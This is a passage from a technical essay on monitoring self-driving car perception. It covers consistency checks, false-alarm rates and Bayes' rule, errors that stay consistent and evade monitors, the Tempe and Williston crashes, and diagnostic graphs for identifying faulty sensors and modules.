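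Two sensors can also disagree when neither is wrong. According to the NTSB, the lidar on the Uber car in Tempe had a range of over 100 m in all directions. The car's radars reached 180 m within beams 20 degrees wide and 65 m within wider ones. If another car was 90 m away and outside every long-range beam, the lidar could correctly report it while the radars correctly reported nothing.

Antonante and colleagues compare the camera's list of obstacles with the fused list, which combines camera and lidar. If a pedestrian appears only on the camera's list, the fusion module may have lost a real person or rightly discarded a false detection. Modules are also less independent than sensors, since two networks that use the same camera both perform worse if dirt covers the lens.

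When a check uses knowledge of the world, a single output can be enough to reveal an error. Antonante and colleagues check that the car's estimated movement between two lidar scans is physically possible for the vehicle, and Kang and colleagues flag any three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. Such checks can catch an error that never changes, such as when the system places a car inside a building for a whole minute.

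But the engineer's knowledge can be wrong too. The woman in Tempe was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. A rule that pedestrians appear on the road only at crosswalks would have raised an alarm if the system had correctly classified her as a pedestrian.

### Which output is wrong

Kang and colleagues write that if the lidar and camera disagree, at least one of them returned an incorrect answer. Antonante and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the test raised a false alarm. Neither conclusion identifies the faulty detector. Identifying it normally takes several overlapping tests, although a test that involves only one output can do so directly. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives the example of a lidar scan in which many points coincide, which indicates a fault in the lidar.

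A change of class is just as ambiguous. If an object's label changes from cyclist to pedestrian, either label or both may be wrong. Kang and colleagues' software can suggest a correction, by default the object's most common label. That default would have failed in Tempe, because the correct label never appeared.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score is the network's own rating of a single output. A low score is not a contradiction, since a correct detection of a distant cyclist may well have one. A high score doesn't guarantee that the output is correct either. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 images of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of these as some digit with a probability of at least 0.95. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that an object the detector misses may have no score at all.

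Consistency checks can catch some of these confident errors. On a video of a street at night, Kang and colleagues' checks found errors with confidence as high as the 94th percentile of all the detector's boxes. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them.

Other monitors test whether an input resembles the training data, which doesn't establish whether the network's output is right. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. For example, a network trained on summer images may recognise a pedestrian in a winter coat but miss one in a T-shirt.

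The evidence for such monitors is mixed. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two simple learned monitors improved safety no more than a random monitor when the task was to detect any misperception. When the task was to detect only hazardous misperceptions, one of the two had the highest safety gain of all the monitors compared.

### Fifteen false alarms a minute

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one check can be intolerable for a car. Suppose a monitor checks one rule for each of 10 objects at 25 frames per second, and 0.1% of the checks on correct outputs raise a false alarm:

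10 × 25 × 60 = 15,000 checks per minute

15,000 × 0.001 = 15 false alarms per minute

To get down to one false alarm an hour, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 900,000 checks. Ten such rules would produce ten times as many false alarms, unless the same events triggered several rules.

Counting events is often more useful than counting frames. If a person walks behind a wall and a rule fails for 25 frames in a row, the monitor has raised 25 alarms about one event. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events for a learned monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will lead to a collision. With one false-alarm event every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

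Very low rates are also hard to measure. The recordings for that test lasted 50 minutes, too short to establish a rate of one false alarm an hour. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour at the 95% confidence level, assuming false alarms occur independently.

### Rare errors and Bayes' rule

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the perception system is wrong. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm, and f the share of correct outputs that do. Bayes' rule gives:

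share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With 15,000 checks a minute, d = 90% and f = 0.1%, the results are:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Real alarms per minute | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 13.5 | 15 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1.35 | 15 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.135 | 15 | 0.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. As the detector improves, real alarms become rare while the false ones persist, so any given alarm is less likely to be real.

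At the setting where the monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues catches half of the frames with missed road users, 27% of its alarms are real. The detector misses road users in 15% of frames. If a better detector missed them in only 1% of frames, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 2% of the alarms would be real.

By Bayes' rule, a check's alarms are more likely to be correct when the detector makes more errors. When Kang and colleagues sampled alarms from their checks, at least 88% pointed to real errors. But their camera detector scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure on nuScenes, and with so many errors to find, a check can easily have a high share of correct alarms.

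The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the system does in response to an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this rate for robots whose neural networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, which tracks how long the robot has gone without making progress, detected 88% of one model's failures. Acting on its alarms would have done more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate had been below about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

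### Waiting for several bad frames

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several violations in a row. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms in neighbouring frames are independent. For the monitor with 15 false alarms a minute, the table compares independent false alarms with a case in which each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame:

| Violations in a row | False alarms if independent | False alarms if half continue | Extra delay |
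|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 per minute | 15 per minute | None |
| 2 | One every 67 minutes | 7.5 per minute | 0.04 s |
| 3 | One every 46 days | 3.75 per minute | 0.08 s |

It is unrealistic to assume that false alarms in successive frames are fully independent, because whatever caused one is often still there 0.04 seconds later. Waiting a few frames filters out brief noise, but it can't correct for a rule that is wrong about the scene, since a person hidden behind a wall, for example, will still be missing three frames later.

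Some rules also have to change before a monitor can wait to see whether a violation persists. The rule about vanishing objects compares each frame with the next, so it fails only once, when the object disappears. To require persistence, the engineer has to store the last frame that contained the object and check that the object is absent from each of the next three.

Waiting for a run of violations delays detection, and the monitor misses every error shorter than the required run. That may be acceptable for flicker that the tracker smooths over anyway. The monitor also misses some errors that last long enough, because a wrong frame doesn't always violate the rule. If each frame of a three-frame error has an independent 90% chance of violating the rule, a monitor that requires three violations in a row catches the error only 73% of the time.

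A delay of 0.08 seconds is small; a car at 45 mph travels about 1.6 m in that time. The car in Tempe travelled between 17 and 20 m during Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software alerted the safety driver to take over during that second, but the driver began to brake only after the impact.

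## Errors that stay consistent over time and go undetected

A detector can make the same mistake in every frame, and a monitor that looks for contradictions will then find none. A wrong output that violates none of the monitor's consistency checks is a consistent error. An alarm is usually good evidence that some output was wrong, but because consistent errors raise no alarm, the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that every output was right.

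### Two scenes with the same object stream

A monitor that receives only the detector's object stream cannot distinguish an empty road from one where the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, because the stream is identical in both cases. It must therefore either raise a false alarm on the empty road or miss the error when the pedestrian is there.

The same limit applies to a monitor with a random or learned component. If it raises an alarm on this stream with probability a, it misses the pedestrian with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm on the empty road with probability a. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any formula or threshold, so the engineer can lower one only by raising the other. Because empty roads are far more common than roads with an undetected pedestrian, a usable monitor must not raise an alarm on this stream.

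The argument assumes that the monitor has no other input. A lidar return from the pedestrian would distinguish the two scenes, because the empty road produces no such return. Extra input helps only if it differs between the scenes, and a second neural network that reads the same camera images may miss the same pedestrian. Sometimes the rest of the object stream differs, for example if the cars ahead swerve around the pedestrian, but this is weak evidence because drivers also swerve around potholes.

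The argument also assumes that the wrong stream would be correct for some other possible scene, which is not always true. No pedestrian runs at 15 m/s, so a monitor with a pedestrian speed rule can detect the error when a motorcyclist is labeled "pedestrian" in every frame. The wrong stream must also match a correct one in everything the monitor reads, including confidence scores and small movements of the boxes. If wrong labels came with unusually low confidence, a monitor could use that to detect them, but only if the difference were larger than the normal variation among correct detections.

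Finally, the streams match only while the error lasts. If the detector suddenly reports the pedestrian 5 m away, an object has appeared in the middle of the view. This violates the rule that a confidently detected object must already have existed, so the monitor raises an alarm. At 30 mph, the car is then less than 0.4 seconds from the pedestrian.

### Kinds of consistent error

| Error | What the monitor reads | Scene in which this would be correct | Input that could expose the error |
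|---|---|---|---|
| Object never detected | No object | The road is empty | Lidar points outside every box |
| Stable wrong class | A cyclist labelled "pedestrian" in every frame | A pedestrian moves in the same way | An independent classifier |
| Constant position offset | A car 1 m too far away | The car really is 1 m further away | Lidar points in front of the box |
| Lasting phantom | A parked car beside the road | A car is parked there | A view from another angle |
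| One cause misleading several sensors | Two sensors that agree on an empty road | The road is empty | A sensor that the cause does not affect |

An object that the detector never reports has no identifier in the object stream. The quantifier "for every object in this frame" ranges only over identifiers in that stream, so no rule about vanishing, jumping or changing class applies to the missed object. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list "Object detector always detects objects" among the assumptions behind their STPL examples. They also assume that each object keeps its identifier over time. A test for overlapping boxes can partly replace that second assumption, but no formula over the same object stream can reveal an object missing from it.

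Later stages of a perception system have the same blind spot. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) traces three targets that an aerial surveillance system missed. One never produced a matching track, so no later stage could examine it. The records did not show whether the detector had missed that target or the tracker had failed to link its detections.

A rule that an object must keep its class cannot detect a class that is consistently wrong. In the Tempe crash, a steady "bicycle" label would have satisfied this rule. How much such an error matters depends on what the car does with the label. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ask how much it matters that a car braked for a cyclist it had misclassified as a pedestrian. They give no simple answer, because a wrong class can also lead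 to an unsafe response.

Constant offsets are a known weakness of detectors that estimate distance from a single camera. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) combines such a detector with a sparse lidar. Its tracker stores a steady distance bias for each object and corrects for it, which is possible only because the lidar provides a second measurement.

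Phantom detections can also persist across frames. In a KITTI recording, one of Motro and Ghosh's lidar detectors reported a vehicle beside the road for several frames, with a confidence of only about 0.15, apparently because a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together resembled one. In their worked example, four such detections would lead a tracker that treats each frame as independent evidence to calculate a 99.8% probability that the vehicle exists, given their other assumptions. But the four frames show almost the same arrangement of objects from almost the same position, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The phantom disappeared when the car's viewpoint changed.

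Adding sensors helps less when one cause affects several of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 0.25% of the time. If fog makes both miss an object 1% of the time and their other misses are independent, both miss the same object about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often. Comparing the two sensors' outputs would not reveal these joint misses.

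### How long detector errors last

Many errors are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which a detector misses an object in a single frame but detects it in the frames before and after. Temporal rules catch this kind of error easily.

Other errors last because their cause lasts. Motro and Ghosh expect a detector to repeat its mistakes on very similar inputs, such as two views of the same object in the same surroundings. In one KITTI recording, their detector missed a distant car ahead for three frames, probably because of the distance and the way black surfaces absorb the lidar's light. A tracker that modeled misses as independent would have given an 11% probability that the car still existed, compared with 87.5% under a model in which misses tend to continue.

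Whether an error is dangerous also depends on how long it lasts. A detector that misses every tenth frame and one that misses a road user for six straight seconds in every minute both detect 90% of frames, but only the second leaves the planner without the object for long. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore model misses using the share of time an object is detected and the average time before the detector switches between finding it and missing it. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

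If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability that a given frame starts a run of 14 misses would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the overall miss rate were still 5% but each miss had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, that probability would be 1.3%. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception, therefore requires an explicit link between single-frame error rates and the probability of a dangerous sequence. That link can change with conditions, for example when rain or snow disturbs many frames in a row.

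When the detector loses an object it has already found, the tracker can fill the gap by predicting where the object went. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested how well this works for a robot moving among pedestrians. It gave seven trackers the same detections and checked whether each kept a pedestrian in the right place, under the same identity, for a full second without any detections. The best tracker succeeded in 45.4% of the gaps and the next best in 37.0%. The other five succeeded in less than 1%.

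A monitor can catch a missed object more easily if the detector found it at first and then lost it, because the disappearance can violate the rule against vanishing objects. After the disappearance, the detector's output looks the same as it would for a scene without the object, so a monitor that starts late or doesn't store its first alarm has no violation left to detect.

Misses that leave no trace are harder to count. *GateTrace* (2026) examines 65 or 66 cases in which a system for crowd video failed to report a poorly visible person crossing a line. In 20 of them, the system output no box within a second of the crossing that could be matched to the person. Some of these cases may involve inaccurate or ambiguous boxes rather than true misses, and crowd cameras differ from car cameras. Public-road statistics may also undercount misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that test drivers notice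 phantom objects more easily than misses because the car often stops or swerves for them.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck's trailer at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, after the truck turned left across its path. The Tesla's driver died. The car was on Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot did not brake or warn the driver.

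The car's cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but none in the last 1 minute 35 seconds, when the car covered about 3 km at 74 mph. The log for that period would have looked much the same on an empty highway. The truck driver and the car driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

None of the temporal rules described so far would have raised an alarm without a detection of the truck. A rule that flagged a minute and a half without a vehicle ahead would have raised one, but it would also raise false alarms on any quiet highway. The software may have made a weak detection and discarded it before logging, in which case a monitor placed earlier in the chain could have checked it.

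The failure also came from the design. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. At the time, none of the companies that the US road safety regulator NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking for such collisions. The car could brake for an object it was unable to classify, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. Requiring both reduces braking for objects that aren't there, but it also means that a miss by either sensor prevents braking. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed to that inattention.

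More recent crashes involve a similar problem. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's newer driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving. These cars perceive the road only with cameras, and they have a monitor that should detect when glare, dust or other conditions degrade the cameras' view. NHTSA found further crashes in which this monitor detected no problem or warned the driver too late. In each of them, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

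### Testing a monitor with injected errors

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) measured how the duration of an error affects a monitor's ability to catch it. They added errors to the CARLA simulator's true list of objects and passed the altered list to a two-part monitor. They used two scenes, a residential area where pedestrians crossed at random and a city intersection with pedestrians and vehicles. Each scene contained more than 1,000 relevant object states.

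The first part of the monitor checks each object's history. It uses the object's speed and heading to predict its next position, and raises an alarm if the reported position is too far from the prediction. It also raises an alarm if the object would have to turn, accelerate or brake implausibly fast to reach the reported position.

The second part compares the object list with the lidar points. It divides the area around the car into square cells and uses the points to compute how likely each cell is to contain an obstacle. A reported object with no occupied cell in its box counts as a phantom, and an occupied cell outside every box counts as a missed object. If the list places another car too far away, the lidar points from that car's near side fall in front of its box and reveal the error.

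| Injected error | Object history check | Lidar check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | Not detected | Over 90% detected from 0.4 m with 0.2 m cells, or from 0.7 m with 0.5 m cells |
| Occasional position offset | Over 95% detected above 0.4 m | Similar, but only about 90% at the intersection |
| Constant speed error | Reliably detected only above 6 m/s | Not detected |
| Occasional speed error | Detected above 2 m/s | Not detected |

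The history check missed constant offsets entirely, because an object that always appears 1 m too far away still moves plausibly. It also became less effective as the researchers injected intermittent offsets more often, because these then lasted several frames and began to resemble constant ones.

The size of the cells limits the lidar check. A small offset may leave a lidar point in the same cell, so the monitor registers no change. Buerkle and colleagues derive the smallest offset that the check is guaranteed to detect:

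√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + allowance for uncertainty in the box's edges

With a 0.1 m margin, the first term is 0.42 m for 0.2 m cells and 0.85 m for 0.5 m cells. The larger cells already worked well at 0.7 m because most offsets don't fall in the worst possible direction. Both cell sizes catch errors of 1 m, about half the width of a lane, which is the study's benchmark for a dangerous position error.

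The researchers' benchmark for speed is 3 m/s, so the monitor can miss constant speed errors twice that large. These errors make an object's stated speed inconsistent with its positions in the object stream. But with updates every 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, an error of 3 m/s shifts the predicted position by only 0.15 to 0.3 m, which is hard to separate from noise. Their calculations suggest that comparing positions over a longer interval would usually help.

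The lidar check reliably catches position errors only when the list places an object too far from the car. If the list places an object too close, its box may still cover the lidar points on the real object's near side. Buerkle and colleagues consider this error less serious because the car will drive more cautiously. Unnecessary braking can still cause a rear-end collision, but *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which uses traffic data from German highways, finds that a false alarm would have to cause emergency braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. Missed objects matter far more than false alarms on those highways.

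The lidar check raised no false alarms until the noise in object positions reached about 0.3 m. The history check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%, which the researchers call negligible. But even a rate of 0.1% can mean many false alarms a minute if it applies to each check of each object.

Buerkle and colleagues also ran the lidar check on real nuScenes recordings, with constant offsets added to the human labels. Detection levelled off at about 90% because the lidar could not reach partly or fully hidden objects. In all these tests, the boxes had the correct size and class. A real detector makes several kinds of error at once, so the results show what the checks can detect in principle more than how often they would work on the road.

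### Inputs that can expose a consistent error

The lidar check is the best-tested remedy for misses and offsets, and each part of the monitor took less than 20 milliseconds on average on a low-power processor. But streets contain walls, hedges and poles, which an object list normally leaves out, so the monitor needs a way to avoid reporting them as missed objects. It also can't correct a wrong class, since an occupied cell looks the same whether it contains a cyclist or a pedestrian. If the detector uses the same lidar and the lidar is misaligned, the boxes and the points shift together and the check passes.

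The simpler STPL rule that every box must contain a lidar point catches a phantom in empty space. It would not catch the phantom vehicle in Motro and Ghosh's example, because the lidar's light reflected off a real bicycle, signpost and poles. The rule also doesn't catch a missed object, because a missed object has no box.

Adding a different kind of sensor can expose errors that come from one sensor's weaknesses. Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so glare that blinds a camera may not affect it. How the car responds when the sensors disagree matters as much as the choice of sensor. In Williston, the car was designed to ignore an unclassified object unless both sensors detected it. Braking whenever either sensor detects something would miss fewer objects, but the car would also brake for false detections from both. As a compromise, the car could just slow down or warn the driver when the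 sensors disagree.

A map can expose cars reported inside buildings and show that a wall explains some lidar points, but it can't list the pedestrians or trucks currently on the road. An engineer could also record places where detectors often report phantom objects and ignore detections there, but this could hide real objects. The aerial surveillance system in *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* learned during flight which places normally contained vehicles. A pickup truck stood across a driveway for the whole flight, so the system came to treat a vehicle there as normal and gave the truck an anomaly score of 0.129, far below the 0.55 needed to flag it.

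Other vehicles can view the scene from a different position. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that cars and roadside sensors share the objects they detect, along with the positions of road users who transmit their location. A monitor would merge these reports into a common model of the scene and compare each car's object list with it. If several cars report a pedestrian and another car doesn't, though it should be able to detect them, the monitor can identify the miss while the car is driving.

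The paper describes a simulation for testing the idea but reports no results. A monitor outside the car may be too slow, while one inside may not be able to keep up with messages from many vehicles. The monitor also has to match objects across lists, even though the objects' positions are uncertain. Cars that use the same detector may miss the same objects, although their different viewpoints should help.

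Messages from the object itself don't depend on any detector. If the truck in Williston had transmitted its position, the signal could have alerted the Tesla that something was crossing the road, even though the car's own system never identified it. After that crash, the NTSB (2017) repeated its recommendations that the US government develop minimum standards for connected-vehicle technology and then require it on all new highway vehicles. Even with that requirement, this check would miss the many pedestrians and cyclists who carry no transmitter.

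## Identifying which module failed: diagnostic graphs and diagnosability

Comparing a camera's output with a lidar's can show that something is wrong without showing which sensor is at fault. Antonante and colleagues distinguish fault detection, which decides whether anything in the perception system has failed, from fault identification, which decides which part has failed. Identification is harder, but a car may need it to choose a response, since a misplaced vehicle on the far side of a divided highway matters less than a missed pedestrian ahead. Engineers can also use it to find the modules that fail most often, and investigators to trace the cause of a crash.

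The usual method is to run several overlapping tests and work out which faults would explain all the results. Computer engineers developed the theory behind this method in the 1960s for machines with many parts that could test one another.

### Processors that test each other

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1967), Preparata, Metze and Chien divide a system into units, each of which tests some of the others. A working unit always reports the correct result, while a faulty unit may report anything. The task is to find the faulty units from the full list of results, called the syndrome, without knowing in advance which testers to trust.

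Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and at most one of them is faulty.

| Faulty unit | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Pass or fail | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |

No pattern of results fits more than one row, so the results always identify the faulty unit. If all three tests fail, at least two units must be faulty.

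To identify up to t faulty units, a system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each one. With only 2t units, the system could split into two halves that each report faults in every unit they test in the other half, and either half could be the faulty one. If fewer than t others test a unit, all of its testers could be faulty, leaving no reliable test of that unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. Otherwise, the system must also meet a condition on how the tests connect groups of units.

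A system's diagnosability is the largest number t of simultaneous faults that the test results are guaranteed to identify correctly. *Diagnosabilities of regular networks* also describes a weaker standard, in which the results only have to narrow the faults down to a small set of units. That might be enough for a car that slows down whenever its camera or lidar could be faulty.

### Diagnostic graphs for perception

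Antonante, Spivak and Carlone applied this theory to self-driving cars in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*. Their diagnostic graph has a node for each run of each module, and an arrow wherever one module can test another. Some tests check that a measurement is within an admissible range, while others compare two sensors or compare a fused estimate with its inputs.

The graph can also link different time steps, for example by testing whether an object has moved too far since the last frame. The researchers monitored four lists of obstacles in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the module that fuses them. A graph with four nodes has a diagnosability of at most 1, but joining two consecutive graphs raised it to 2. A module that fails in both time steps counts as two faults, so a diagnosability of 2 does not mean that the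 monitor can identify two modules with lasting faults.

A comparison between two sensors also differs from one processor testing another. An error in either sensor normally makes the comparison fail, so neither one is really the tester. In their later paper, Antonante and colleagues therefore replace the arrows with a graph that links each test to its scope, the list of faults it might reveal. Each fault is a specific failure mode, such as "the camera's output misses an obstacle". They define three models of what a test returns:

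| Model | No fault in scope | Some faults, but not all | Every fault in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

Weak-OR allows for two classifiers giving the same wrong label. Weaker-OR is the easiest to achieve in practice. The Noisy-OR model allows for false alarms and gives each fault a detection probability.

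The graph can also contain relations that no test measures. One is that a module has failed if its output is wrong. Another could be the probability that a camera error carries over into the fused list.

### Three obstacle estimates compared in pairs

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar produce estimates A, B and C of the obstacles ahead, and a monitor compares each pair.

| Wrong estimates | A and B | A and C | B and C |
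|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B and C, with different errors | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B and C, with the same error | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All three, with the same error | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If only one estimate is wrong, it is the one that the two failed tests have in common. The diagnosability is 1, the most that three units allow. But if B and C share an error, the results are identical to those for a fault in A alone. A monitor that looks for the fewest faults then identifies A as faulty, although A is the only correct estimate. For example, the camera could detect a pedestrian whom both the lidar and the radar miss. A car that acted on the diagnosis would then discard the one correct detection.

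The guarantee covers only one fault, so this case, which has two, doesn't violate it. But the monitor can't determine from the test results how many faults there are. If all three estimates share an error, every test passes because the estimates still agree.

How often picking A is a mistake depends on how often B and C fail together. Suppose each estimate is wrong 5% of the time, and B and C always make the same error when both are wrong. If all errors are independent, picking A is a mistake in 5% of the cases with this pattern. If fog or another shared cause makes B and C both fail 1% of the time, and each is still wrong 5% of the time overall, picking A is a mistake in 19% of these cases.

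An experiment with PerSyS, the monitor in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, shows a similar problem. The researchers injected false GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time into a simulated car running Apollo. The monitor compared the GPS, the car's motion sensor and Apollo's fused position. It detected the failure in every test, but with a single graph it never identified the faulty modules. The false readings had also corrupted the fused position, so there were two faults in a graph that could diagnose only one. If the fused position follows the GPS closely, those two agree with each other and disagree with the motion sensor, the same pattern that a shared error in B and C produces.

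With two consecutive graphs, PerSyS correctly identified both the GPS and the fused position as faulty in 46.43% of cases. The added tests compare each output with its own previous value, so a sudden jump in the GPS reading is direct evidence of a GPS fault. These tests probably help most when the error begins or ends, because a constant error produces no further jumps. The researchers suggest adding another position source, such as a camera that tracks the car's own movement.

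### Choosing the best explanation

Antonante and colleagues compare three kinds of identification algorithm. The deterministic one looks for the smallest set of faults that could have produced the test results. With the Weaker-OR model, the tests require only that each failed test have at least one fault in its scope. In the example, the failed tests require "A or B" and "A or C", so the algorithm chooses A alone, which satisfies both, over the pair B and C.

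If the number of faults does not exceed the graph's diagnosability, this method is guaranteed to identify them correctly. The general problem is NP-complete, but a perception system has only tens or hundreds of failure modes, few enough for standard optimisation software to handle.

The guarantee also depends on the tests meeting the model's assumptions, and the position test in the paper's experiment may not. In the experiment, an obstacle's position counts as wrong if the error is more than 2.5 m, and the test fails if two matched positions differ by at least 2.5 m. Suppose a car is 22 m away, and the camera places it at 20 m and the lidar at 24 m. Both positions count as correct, but the test fails because they are 4 m apart. A threshold above 5 m would rule out such false alarms, but the test would then miss more real errors.

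The probabilistic algorithm can treat a failed test as a false alarm. It uses a factor graph, which multiplies together the probability of each test result and the prior probability of each fault:

probability of a set of faults, given the results ∝ (probability of each test result, given those faults) × (prior probability of those faults)

The algorithm then looks for the most probable set of faults, using probabilities it learns from labelled examples. Finding this set exactly can be very slow, so Antonante and colleagues use belief propagation, which is exact for tree-shaped graphs and usually a good approximation for others.

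Suppose each estimate in the example is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. Under Noisy-OR, let each fault have a 90% chance of making a test fail, and each correct estimate a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If A disagrees with B and C, but B and C agree with each other, the probability that only A is wrong is 97%, and the probability that B and C are wrong and A is right is 0.05%.

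That second figure is far too low if B and C tend to make the same mistakes. In the Noisy-OR model, a second fault makes a test more likely to fail, so the comparison between B and C would fail 99% of the time if both were wrong. But when both make the same error, their outputs agree and the comparison passes. The framework allows other probability models, so an engineer could set a separate pass probability for when both are wrong.

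The learned algorithms are graph neural networks. Each test result and each failure mode is a node. Connected nodes exchange numerical messages over several rounds, and then the network classifies each failure mode as present or absent. The network can learn patterns that an engineer did not write down. But it can't distinguish two situations with identical test results, so it normally gives both the answer that was more common in training.

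Neither the probabilistic nor the learned algorithms offer a guarantee for every case. Antonante and colleagues instead bound the average number of mistakes, where a mistake is a failure mode that the algorithm wrongly reports as present or absent. With probability at least 1 − δ:

average mistakes on new samples ≤ average mistakes on W labelled samples + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2W)

N is the number of failure modes. With 16 failure modes, 165 labelled samples and 95% confidence, the last term adds 1.7 mistakes per sample. The bound assumes that the samples are independent and that new situations come from the same distribution as the samples. It limits only the average number of mistakes, so a particular emergency could have more.

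### The overturned truck

The tests of both versions used Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator from LG. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. It varied the scene with rain, darkness and traffic, and ran each of four variants ten times, with the truck in the car's lane in half of the runs. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that included it, which led to 14 collisions.

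PerSyS rated a disagreement as severe if it concerned an object in the car's own lane. On average, it reported a severe fault about four seconds before impact. The researchers conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the crashes.

They classed between 91.53% and 100% of severe faults as correct, depending on the version of the scene. These percentages and those for false severe faults add up to 100% in every version, and a figure such as 99.42% can't be a share of ten runs. The percentages therefore seem to be the share of severe reports that were right, not the share of crashes the monitor would have prevented. Rain caused the most false reports, because Apollo sometimes detected wet patches of road as obstacles.

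### Ten scenarios in the simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested the later algorithms on ten kinds of difficult scene, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, a cyclist crossing at a junction, cars cutting in, traffic cones in the lane and two turkeys on the road. They varied the time of day and the weather. The faults were Apollo's own errors, not injected ones, and the researchers identified them by comparing Apollo's outputs with the simulator's ground truth.

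The monitor compared every pair among the camera, lidar, radar and fused obstacle lists. For each of the six pairs, it tested whether the lists contained the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles had similar positions, and whether they had the same class, for a total of 18 tests. It only compared obstacles that were within 5 m of a drivable lane and that both sources should have been able to detect.

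Comparing obstacle counts is a crude way to find missed obstacles. If the lidar misses a pedestrian but reports a nonexistent obstacle elsewhere, the count is still correct and the test passes. The position test may then fail, but it would indicate a misplaced obstacle instead of a missed one. The researchers used the same three tests to label Apollo's errors against the ground truth, so the labels have the same weakness.

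The graph has 16 failure modes: three for each of the four outputs and one for each module. Its diagnosability depends heavily on how the tests behave:

| Test model | Diagnosability |
|---|---|
| OR | 5 |
| Weak-OR | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | 0 |

A diagnosability of 3 covers only one faulty module, because each faulty module counts at least twice, once for itself and once for its output. With two faulty modules, the outputs can split two against two. For example, the fused list might repeat the camera's error while the lidar and radar are both correct. The monitor would get the same results if the lidar and radar shared an error and the other two were correct.

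Under Weaker-OR, even a single fault can pass every test, so there is no guarantee. The researchers used this model for the deterministic algorithm in the experiment.

They compared their algorithms with two simple rules. One reports every fault in the scope of a failed test. The other ranks the sources by reliability, with radar first, then the fused list, the lidar and the camera, and attributes each failed test to the less reliable of the two. The table shows how often each method was right about whether a failure mode was present:

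| Method | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| Best graph neural network overall (GraphSAGE) | 96.46% | 81.97% |
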